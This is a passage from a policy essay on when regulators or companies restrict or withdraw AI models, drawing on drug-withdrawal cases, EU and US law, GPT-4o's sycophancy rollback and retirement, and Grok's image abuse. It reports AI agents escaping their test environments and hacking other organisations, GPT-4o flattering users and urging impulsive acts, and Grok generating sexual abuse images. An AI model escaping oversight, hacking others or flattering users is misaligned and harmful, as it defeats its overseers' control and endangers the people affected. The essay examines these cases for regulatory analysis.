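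A company may be able to avoid all this by negotiating. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can start a formal dialogue before the Commission requests any measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This could get results quickly, but how good they are would depend on how well the AI Office can judge whether the promised safeguards work.

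The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with informal technical discussions and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. If people use them, these channels could become a modest equivalent of the FDA's database of side-effect reports.

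### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first major dispute over these powers involves models that were still in testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

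By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service.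 The Act's wording supports him on this point, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and a company that loses control of an agent hasn't supplied it to anyone.

An unnamed Commission official, also quoted by Bot Mutiny, took a different view. The official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of OpenAI's agent hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident did affect customers in the EU, but the definition depends on what a company was using the model for, and an accident doesn't obviously change that.

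The Commission also told Soares, more broadly, that a provider's duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This is compatible with the official's statement only if the duties apply during testing and the Commission chooses not to enforce them until something escapes. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could make its case more easily if the company later released the model in the EU, because the exemption covers only the period before release.

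Drug law avoids most of this problem. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, a company must register a new drug with the FDA before studying it in people in the United States, so the agency knows about the drug years before anyone can buy it. The AI Office depends more on what companies choose to report. According to Soares, the EU has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a separate escape in May.

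Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy for a model that nobody can buy. Pandit suggests regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem, which would deal directly with this type of failure. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the existing powers are sufficient, but he told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

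### What US law allows

The United States has no general system for approving AI models or ordering them off the market. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set out to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Just Security article, the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. It instead creates a voluntary review. The National Security Agency and other agencies are to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and developers can give the government up to 30 days, reduced from 90 in an earlier draft, to examine a model that passes the threshold.

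The government soon showed that it didn't need a licensing system to stop a model. After Anthropic expanded access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the White House imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Londoño writes that Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down altogether. Fable returned some weeks later with new safeguards, which limit what it can do and pass requests to weaker models more often.

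The FDA took almost 22 months to end terfenadine's approval, but it published its evidence and legal grounds and let the companies request a hearing. In Fable's case, according to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence, produced no report of an expert evaluation and lifted the controls after private talks. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and had been assured that the model was safe. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but thinks this informal system may be worse, because companies can't tell what would make a model safe enough to release.

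The government may sometimes have to act faster than the FDA did with terfenadine, but it could still publish its reasons and hear the company's objections. US drug law already allows an emergency suspension before the hearing. A similar rule for AI would let the government stop a dangerous model within days but require officials to justify the decision soon afterwards.

Existing agencies also have some power over particular products or practices. The FDA can act against unsafe medical devices that use AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents in October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the maker of the photo app Ever to destroy face-recognition models trained on users' pictures. That case was about how the company obtained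 and used the pictures, so it is only a partial precedent for removing a model because of a dangerous failure.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers:

- A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, also from July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it.
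- A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft comes closest to giving the government the FDA's powers, because it would let the government stop a model before release. The July shutdown bill is more like the emergency suspension of a drug. The FRONTIER Act would mostly give regulators better information, which they would need to use either power well.

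State law currently offers little more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the Act doesn't let the state order a model off the market. Courts may provide another route. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the Hugging Face hack broke the state's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

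The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would do so for three years. If Congress blocked state rules without creating a federal power to withdraw models, companies would face fewer legal limits than they do now.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Soares reports that they have committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The code's safety chapter also commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its systemic risks become unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission must take these commitments into account when it sets a fine.

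Letting each AI company set its own criteria for acceptable risk is a weakness. In 1998, when cisapride's stronger warning was new, Janssen might well have considered the drug's risks acceptable. A useful commitment would name a measurable result that triggers withdrawal, much as doctors following dofetilide's label stop the drug when the QTc passes 500 ms.

Anthropic's safety policy came closer to this in October 2024. Anthropic promised to withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one if the model's abilities required safeguards that the company couldn't provide, even temporarily. It has since rewritten the policy, which it was free to do. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* (Noema) argues that companies have already broken voluntary commitments, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who concludes that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

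Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to pause the development of new models so that safety research can catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea. A pause would give researchers more time to find dangerous failures, but it wouldn't remove a model that people are already using.

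## How much benefit is at stake, and whether a safer substitute exists

Whether a regulator or the company itself makes the decision, it has to compare what users would lose with the harm they would avoid. A simple rule helps in thinking about this, though no regulator uses it as a formula:

Keep the product under restriction if b > p(1 − e)h. Otherwise, withdraw it.

- b is the benefit per user over the best alternative.
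- p is the chance that a user suffers the harmful event if there are no restrictions.
- e is the share of that risk that restrictions remove in practice, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- h is the size of the harm when the event happens.

The right-hand side is the average harm per user that remains after restrictions. Both sides must use the same unit, such as deaths, and cover the same period of use.

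People easily overestimate b when they forget the alternative. A drug may relieve hay fever completely and still have a b of almost zero if another drug relieves it just as well. The alternative's dangers also affect b. Cisapride's b was higher for patients whose only other choice was metoclopramide, which can cause lasting movement disorders, than for those who did well on omeprazole.

### The same risk in two different drugs

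Suppose a hay fever drug causes TdP in 1 of every 10,000 users, and 15% of cases are fatal, the middle of the 10 to 20% range that Wu and colleagues give. Without restrictions, the average harm is:

p × h = 1/10,000 × 0.15 = 0.000015 deaths per user

That is 15 deaths among a million users. Restrictions that remove 90% of the risk would reduce that to 1.5 deaths. But once patients can take an equally good drug without the risk, as they could when fexofenadine replaced terfenadine, b is close to zero and even 1.5 deaths are too many.

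If there is no equal substitute, a regulator has to weigh hay fever relief against deaths. Suppose it values preventing one death at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies typically do. Fifteen deaths per million users then cost $150 per user, so the drug is worth keeping only if the average user gains more than $150 worth of relief over the next best treatment. If restrictions removed 90% of the risk, that threshold would fall to $15.

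Suppose a second drug carries the same risk but prevents one death per 1,000 users that no alternative would prevent. Among a million users it saves 1,000 people and kills 15, so the benefit is about 67 times the harm. Withdrawing this drug would be a mistake even if every doctor ignored the label.

The value of e matters most for drugs between these extremes. A third drug, for a heart condition, might also save 1,000 people per million but cause TdP in 3% of users. The table compares all three, per million users:

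| Drug | Deaths prevented beyond the best alternative | TdP deaths if e = 0 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.9 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever drug with an equal substitute | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Withdraw |
| Life-saving drug with the same risk | 1,000 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Keep |
| Life-saving drug with a high risk | 1,000 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 450 | Keep only if e is above 0.78 |

The value of e can differ between groups of patients. For dofetilide, dosing by kidney function seems to have given an e of about 0.86 in atrial fibrillation and similar disorders, but only 0.38 in severe heart failure. If the third drug had the same values, 630 deaths per million would remain in the first group and 2,790 in the second. The regulator should then keep the drug available for the first group but not the second.

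The rule leaves out some important things. Restrictions can reduce the benefit as well as the risk, for example when a patient lives too far from a specialist allowed to prescribe the drug. An average b can hide large differences between patients, such as cisapride users with heartburn and the few facing bowel surgery. If a product harms people who don't use it, that harm has to be added to the right-hand side.

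### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a good test of the rule because the company withdrew some version of it from ChatGPT three times in ten months. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had started to train it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

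OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

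The rule makes this decision easy because the substitute was the version people had been using a few days earlier, so they lost almost nothing by going back to it. OpenAI didn't need to know how often flattery leads to serious harm, because b was close to zero and may have been negative. OpenAI also had good reason to hurry. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a harm to one in a million of them would have affected 500 people.

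The older version of GPT-4o was safer than the update, but *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, describes it as still sycophantic after the rollback. Although OpenAI could undo the update in a day, it had no version of GPT-4o without this fault.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that users lost the old model as soon as their account received the new one. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, whose subscriptions started at $20 a month, but not for people on the free version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future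 removal.

OpenAI soon restricted GPT-4o in another way. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of the user's choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) describes how this became part of the dispute. The measure targeted the conversations where GPT-4o was most likely to do harm, but many of its keenest users valued it for those same conversations, so the measure probably reduced the benefit, b, along with the risk.

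On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because newer models now had better personalities, more support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The second reason is weak. GPT-4o was available only to paying customers, who by then had to select it from a submenu for each new chat, so these restrictions had reduced its use. According to To Vima, 0.1% could still have meant hundreds of thousands of people. The share of customers who use a product also doesn't measure how much each of them benefits, since a drug like arsenic trioxide may save the lives of the few people who take it.

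OpenAI's announcement didn't mention harm as a reason for retiring the model. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. In the rule's terms, they thought e was too low and a safer substitute was available.

A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. These figures aren't enough to estimate p, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. GPT-4o was also the default model for over a year, so it would probably appear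 in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

Some users believe GPT-4o saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt. To apply the rule to suicide, one would need to know how many deaths GPT-4o prevented and caused, and how many the replacement would have prevented and caused among the same people.

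The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, the service that lets developers build a model into their own products (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). It removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's on 17 February. Yiwen Wu reports that the most recent fixed version still available in August 2026 dated from November 2024. Some users had already prepared for the loss by building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Anyone who moved from ChatGPT to a home-made version may have ended up with fewer safeguards.

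### Was the replacement as good?

No newer model could replace GPT-4o as exactly as fexofenadine replaced terfenadine. To Vima suggests that GPT-4o was both popular and potentially harmful because it tended to build emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people. If so, GPT-4o was more like dofetilide, and a replacement without the danger might also lack what people liked.

The evidence on this is mixed. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that newer models were colder. They ran 14 scripted conversations, such as one with a grieving user and one with a teenager who self-harms, five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Another AI model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 using criteria based on clinical psychology:

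| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Some conversations showed larger gaps than the averages. When the teenager first talked about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding harmful advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. The newer model was probably safer for someone in danger, although it was more likely to give advice best left to a professional.

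Human experts rated GPT-5 less favourably in *When AI Gives Advice*, which compared popular advice from Reddit with advice from AI models. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Neither comparison settles whether GPT-4o had a good substitute when OpenAI retired it, because the replacement by then was GPT-5.2, a later model that OpenAI had adjusted in response to the complaints. But together they suggest that GPT-5 was an imperfect substitute in August 2025, when OpenAI first tried to make everyone switch.

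### Who lost by the removal

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people had spent a long time learning how to get good results from the model. One wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business".

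Yiwen Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the user's relationship with the model, and 28% claimed nothing else was equivalent. Another 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

These are percentages of posts, and few people wrote them. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while hundreds of thousands of people may still have been using GPT-4o each day at the end. People had little reason to post if they switched without trouble or if the model had harmed them without their noticing. The posts therefore show what kinds of loss people suffered but not how common each kind was.

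Some of the loss was also temporary. A business can adapt its instructions to a new model if it has time, and OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o partly to give people longer to move their work. A sudden removal disrupts users' work while they switch, in addition to whatever they lose permanently. As with citalopram's lower dose limit, the change was harder on existing users than on new ones. OpenAI could have avoided much of the disruption in August by closing GPT-4o to new users first and giving existing users a few months' notice.

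### Why the benefit of an AI model is hard to measure

Researchers can test a single-purpose AI product much as they would test a drug. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot is meant to improve students' well-being. GPT-4o, by contrast, had many uses, including helping people write code, plan novels and get through a divorce.

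Companies often rely on users' ratings instead, since people can rate any kind of conversation. But ratings can be misleading. Users liked the April update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Longer studies have found other problems.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI model about relationships every day for five days. Some talked to a model that had information about them or remembered earlier conversations, and others talked to one that did neither. Changes in how useful and competent the model seemed, and in how close people felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. People may therefore rate a model above an equally good replacement because they have used it for longer.

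Users can be strongly attached to an AI system without benefiting from it. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered an open-weight model to vary how strongly it encouraged friendship with its users. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short conversations. People initially found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet people grew sadder about parting from the model over the month, especially if they had a friendlier version, and those versions did not measurably improve their emotional health or social lives.

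Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the model more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence. They estimated that the friendlier versions produced one extra case for every 23 users. Removing GPT-4o did real harm to the people it distressed, but their distress isn't good evidence that the model had been improving their lives.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about their hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later reported following the model's advice, but two to three weeks after the conversation, that group's well-being had improved no more than the control group's.

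But this trial can't give a value for b. Everyone in it talked to GPT-4o, so it compared two uses of the same model rather than GPT-4o with an alternative. A single conversation is also very different from months of daily use, and an average over the general population would hide a large benefit to a few lonely or desperate people.

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates the benefit of AI chatbots from how much money American users would want to give them up for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 and the median $11.40. With 115 million adult users, the average implies a total benefit of about $172 billion a year.

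If preventing a death is again worth $10 million, one extra death per million users each month costs $10 per user. The median user's benefit would barely exceed that, while the average benefit would be about twelve times as high because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. Adding up everyone's benefits means using the average, so the rule's result depends heavily on that minority.

Even the average is far too high to serve as b for a single model. A related page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, includes a survey question about giving up "all AI tools" at once. Someone who would want $100 to give up all chatbots might want only $2 to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, or might prefer the newer model. It would be more useful to ask people about the switch, ideally after they had used both models for several weeks.

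OpenAI could have learned more from a randomised trial. It could have moved a random group of willing GPT-4o users to the new model a few months before everyone else, then compared the two groups' work, mood and need for medical help. The trial would have measured the common benefits and harms of switching, but could easily have missed the rarest ones, as drug trials often miss TdP.

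## Whether warnings and limits change what people do

When a product's benefit and danger are both large, the choice between restriction and withdrawal can depend on e, the share of the risk that restrictions remove in practice. Researchers can rarely measure e for TdP directly, because even a large study may include only a handful of cases. They usually measure earlier steps instead, such as how often doctors prescribe a drug to patients who shouldn't have it, or how many patients reach a QTc of 500 ms. These measures can mislead, because doctors may change their prescribing without preventing any harm.

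### Cisapride before and after the 1998 warning

In June 1998 the FDA revised cisapride's boxed warning to rule out the drug for patients with certain illnesses and for those taking certain other medicines. The maker also wrote to health professionals. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, 2000) compared the year before this change with the year after it, using data from two managed care organisations, which insure people and oversee their treatment, and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes.

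The study included people who had been enrolled for at least 180 days and had received at least one prescription for cisapride. There were 24,840 in the first year and 22,459 in the second, and some people were in both groups. The researchers used computerised records of each patient's care to find out who had a contraindication:

| Site | Users with a contraindication, July 1997 to June 1998 | July 1998 to June 1999 | Relative fall |
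|---|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% | 8% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% | 3% |

If only these patients had been at risk from cisapride, and all equally so, the warning's e would have been between 0.03 and 0.08. The true value could be higher, since some doctors may have kept prescribing the drug but lowered the dose or done an ECG. It could also be lower, because cisapride harmed some people with no known risk factor.

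Contraindicated use was only slightly less common among patients who started cisapride after the warning, so the doctors' reluctance to stop a drug that was working doesn't seem to fully explain their behavior. The total number of users fell by about 10%, so the warning may have put some doctors off the drug altogether. If so, it also deprived some suitable patients of a useful treatment.

The FDA helped to pay for this study, according to *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary by AHRQ, another US health agency. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000), which had an author from cisapride's maker, Janssen, reached a more favourable result. It followed 38,757 managed care patients from July 1993 to December 1998 and looked only at cisapride prescriptions that overlapped with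 a forbidden medicine, which made up about 3.7% of the total. A warning in February 1995 had no significant effect, but this share fell by 15% after a label change and letter in October 1995, and by another 30% after June 1998.

The two studies can both be right, because Guo and colleagues counted only dangerous drug combinations, whereas Smalley also counted illnesses such as heart disease. A doctor can avoid a combination by choosing a different antibiotic for a week, but a patient with heart disease would have to give up cisapride. Guo and colleagues also followed prescribing for only six months after the 1998 warning, so they could have missed a later rise. Even if the 30% drop they found is correct, more than two-thirds of the dangerous combinations continued.

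The study also found that the same pharmacy had dispensed both drugs in 97% of the overlapping cases, and the same doctor had prescribed both in 51%. So in nearly every case, one pharmacy had the information it needed to stop the combination.

### Alerts at the moment of prescribing

A letter warning doctors about a drug reaches them weeks or months before they see a patient to whom the warning applies. But a computer alert appears while someone is ordering the drug, and it can take into account that patient's other medicines and test results.

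One of the best results for this approach involved cisapride. In *Impact of a web-based clinical information system on cisapride drug interactions*, McMullin, Reichley and colleagues (1999) evaluated a second layer of checking on top of a commercial alert program. It screened for new drugs that the first program didn't cover and raised a second alert when staff overrode the first. Dangerous combinations fell from 9.0% of cisapride orders in 1994 and 1995 to 3.1% in the next two years, a reduction of 66%. The share of affected patients who went home still taking the combination fell from 36.2% to 7.7%. The 1995 label changes may have contributed, but the fall was much larger than the one Guo and colleagues found after those changes.

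Tisdale, Jaynes and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of a Clinical Decision Support System for Reducing the Risk*, measured QT prolongation as well as prescribing. Their system alerted the pharmacist when a doctor ordered a TdP-causing drug for a hospital patient at moderate or high risk. The pharmacist could then discuss alternatives or closer monitoring with the doctor. The researchers compared 1,200 patients before the system started with 1,200 afterwards. The odds of QT prolongation were 35% lower with the system, and the odds that a patient would get a risky non-cardiac drug were 21% lower.

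A much larger study found no such benefit. Rosenberg (2025), in *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, analysed 178,097 hospital stays in one US health system. An alert interrupted doctors who ordered any of ten QT-prolonging drugs for a patient with a past QTc of 500 ms or more. Doctors removed the order about 60% of the time, but the risk of QT prolongation did not fall after the hospitals introduced the alerts.

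The comparison has weaknesses. Fewer than 3% of the hospital stays came from before the alerts, and doctors may have found more QT prolongation afterwards because they did more ECGs. The alerts also had limited scope to help, because patients who triggered one can have accounted for at most about a sixth of the cases. They were about twice as likely to develop QT prolongation as other patients, but made up only 8% of the total.

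Doctors' responses also depended heavily on the drug. After an alert, they removed about 70% of orders for azithromycin and ondansetron, but only 16% for citalopram and 11% for sotalol. A doctor can usually find another antibiotic or anti-nausea drug, but a patient may have been taking citalopram for years. So e, like b, depends partly on whether the patient has a good alternative.

Doctors often respond to an alert by watching the patient more closely instead of changing the treatment. *Clinician Responses to a Clinical Decision Support Advisory* (2022) reports that doctors in 30 hospitals ordered an ECG after 20.3% of 7,794 alerts and cancelled the drug after 10.2%. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 154 patients on two wards in Geneva after their doctors had overridden an alert. Most had an ECG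 within a week, but doctors changed the treatment of only three (2%). The figure is low partly because the study left out doctors who had heeded the alert at once. All three changes followed an ECG that showed a QTc above 500 ms, so monitoring found a few patients in danger.

Doctors have some reason to ignore these alerts. The Geneva system counted every medicine a patient was allowed to request, even if they hadn't taken it, and this caused nearly half of the high-risk alerts. The review *Risk assessment tools for QT prolonging pharmacotherapy in older adults* describes a Dutch scoring system that did little better than chance when researchers tested it at a second hospital. It identified 77% of the patients with a prolonged QTc, but also flagged more than 70% of those without one. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* cites evidence that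 doctors ignore over 90% of alerts about QT interactions. If most alerts are false, busy doctors learn to dismiss the important ones too.

### What 762 cases in Sweden can show

Many patients who develop TdP are still taking drugs that carry warnings about it. Andersson, Fastbom and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribed drugs and comorbidities as risk factors for Torsades de Pointes arrhythmia*, identified all 762 people in Sweden with a first recorded diagnosis of TdP between 2006 and 2017. In the 90 days before diagnosis, pharmacies had dispensed at least one drug from CredibleMeds' three risk categories to 450 of them (59%), or 32% if the conditional-risk category is excluded. About 44% had an illness that raises the risk, such as heart failure, and 73% had a risk drug, a risk illness or both.

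It is tempting to conclude that risk drugs caused 59% of the cases, or that the warnings failed that often. A study of cases alone can't show either. To estimate the drugs' effect, one also needs to know how many similar people without TdP were taking them. If a is the share of TdP patients who took a risk drug and c is the share among similar people without TdP, the odds ratio is:

Odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [c / (1 − c)]

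When a is 0.59, the ratio still depends on c. If c is also 0.59, the ratio is 1, which would give no sign that the drugs had any effect. If c is 0.30, the ratio is about 3.4.

Andersson and colleagues roughly compared the TdP patients with all Swedes aged 65 or over. The TdP patients' odds of having received sotalol were 7.3 times as high, their odds for citalopram were 1.7 times as high, and their odds for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were about half as high. But 28% of the TdP patients were under 65, and doctors prescribe sotalol to people whose hearts already beat irregularly. The ciprofloxacin result is another reason for caution, since nobody thinks the drug protects against TdP. The register also left out drugs given in hospital, where many patients receive antibiotics and anti-nausea drugs.

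The cases also do not show how well warnings work. If a doctor reads a label and prevents TdP by choosing another drug, that patient never enters the register. In the registered cases, some doctors may have known about the risk and judged that the patient needed the drug anyway.

Nearly three-quarters of the patients on a known-risk drug had also received another risk drug, a warning sign that a computer can easily detect. But 27% of all the patients had neither a risk drug nor a risk illness on record. Restrictions based only on prescriptions and diagnoses would have missed these patients, some of whom may have had low potassium, which the study didn't count.

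### Warnings that people must heed and limits that a system enforces

A warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts on it each time, whereas an enforced limit applies unless someone makes an effort to get around it. Most hospital alerts are closer to warnings, because the doctor can dismiss them with a click.

Researchers at two Philadelphia hospitals randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to normal practice or to an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order 57% of the time after the alert, compared with 14% in normal practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed urgent treatment for four patients. An enforced limit can be more effective than a warning and still do harm, because it also stops exceptions that a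 doctor would have been right to make.

Simple warnings can sometimes change behaviour almost as much. The FDA's 40 mg limit on citalopram was only advice, yet doctors soon reduced the dose for most of the veterans who were taking more. *Outcomes of Citalopram Dosage Risk Mitigation in a Veteran Population* (2016) reports that the veterans' health service sent out its own bulletin within a week, and that few of the patients later had their dose raised again. Anyone could check citalopram's limit against the prescription, whereas cisapride's label required doctors to know a patient's illnesses and every other medicine the patient took. However, the later hospital admissions suggested that a warning can be widely followed without making patients safer.

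Loperamide, a diarrhoea drug sold without prescription, is a closer parallel to the deliberate misuse of AI. It is safe at the recommended maximum of 8 mg a day, but some people take more than 100 mg to get high or to relieve opioid withdrawal, which can cause TdP. The FDA issued a warning in June 2016 and later limited the packaging. According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Approves New Loperamide Packaging*, a carton may contain no more than 48 mg, with each dose sealed separately. Taking 100 mg a day therefore requires buying more than two cartons and opening dozens of blisters each day.

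Patel, Rine and colleagues (2023), in *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022*, found that serious cases rose from 0.05 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 0.11 in 2017, then fell by about 64% to 0.04 in 2022. The warning alone didn't immediately stop the rise. The fall began before the last packaging rules in September 2019, so smaller packs can't explain all of it, and changes in the use of other opioids may also have contributed. Still, the results suggest that a limit can be useful even if people can evade it, because even those who misuse a drug may give up if getting it becomes inconvenient enough.

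### Grok's image tool

AI companies can enforce limits more directly than drug regulators can, because every request to a model on their servers passes through their software. A filter that blocks a request is like a pharmacy that refuses to fill a prescription. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of how much a filter's effectiveness depends on where the company puts it.

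In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X gave Grok photos of real adults and children and asked it to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure, and a total of about 3 million sexualised images, from a sample of the images Grok made over 11 days. xAI's usage policy already prohibited sexualised images of children and pornographic images of real people, but it did little to prevent them.

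The company then added limits in stages. On 9 January 2026 it let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account on X, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. This may have reduced the number of images, but a paying user could do the same harm as before. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they were illegal.

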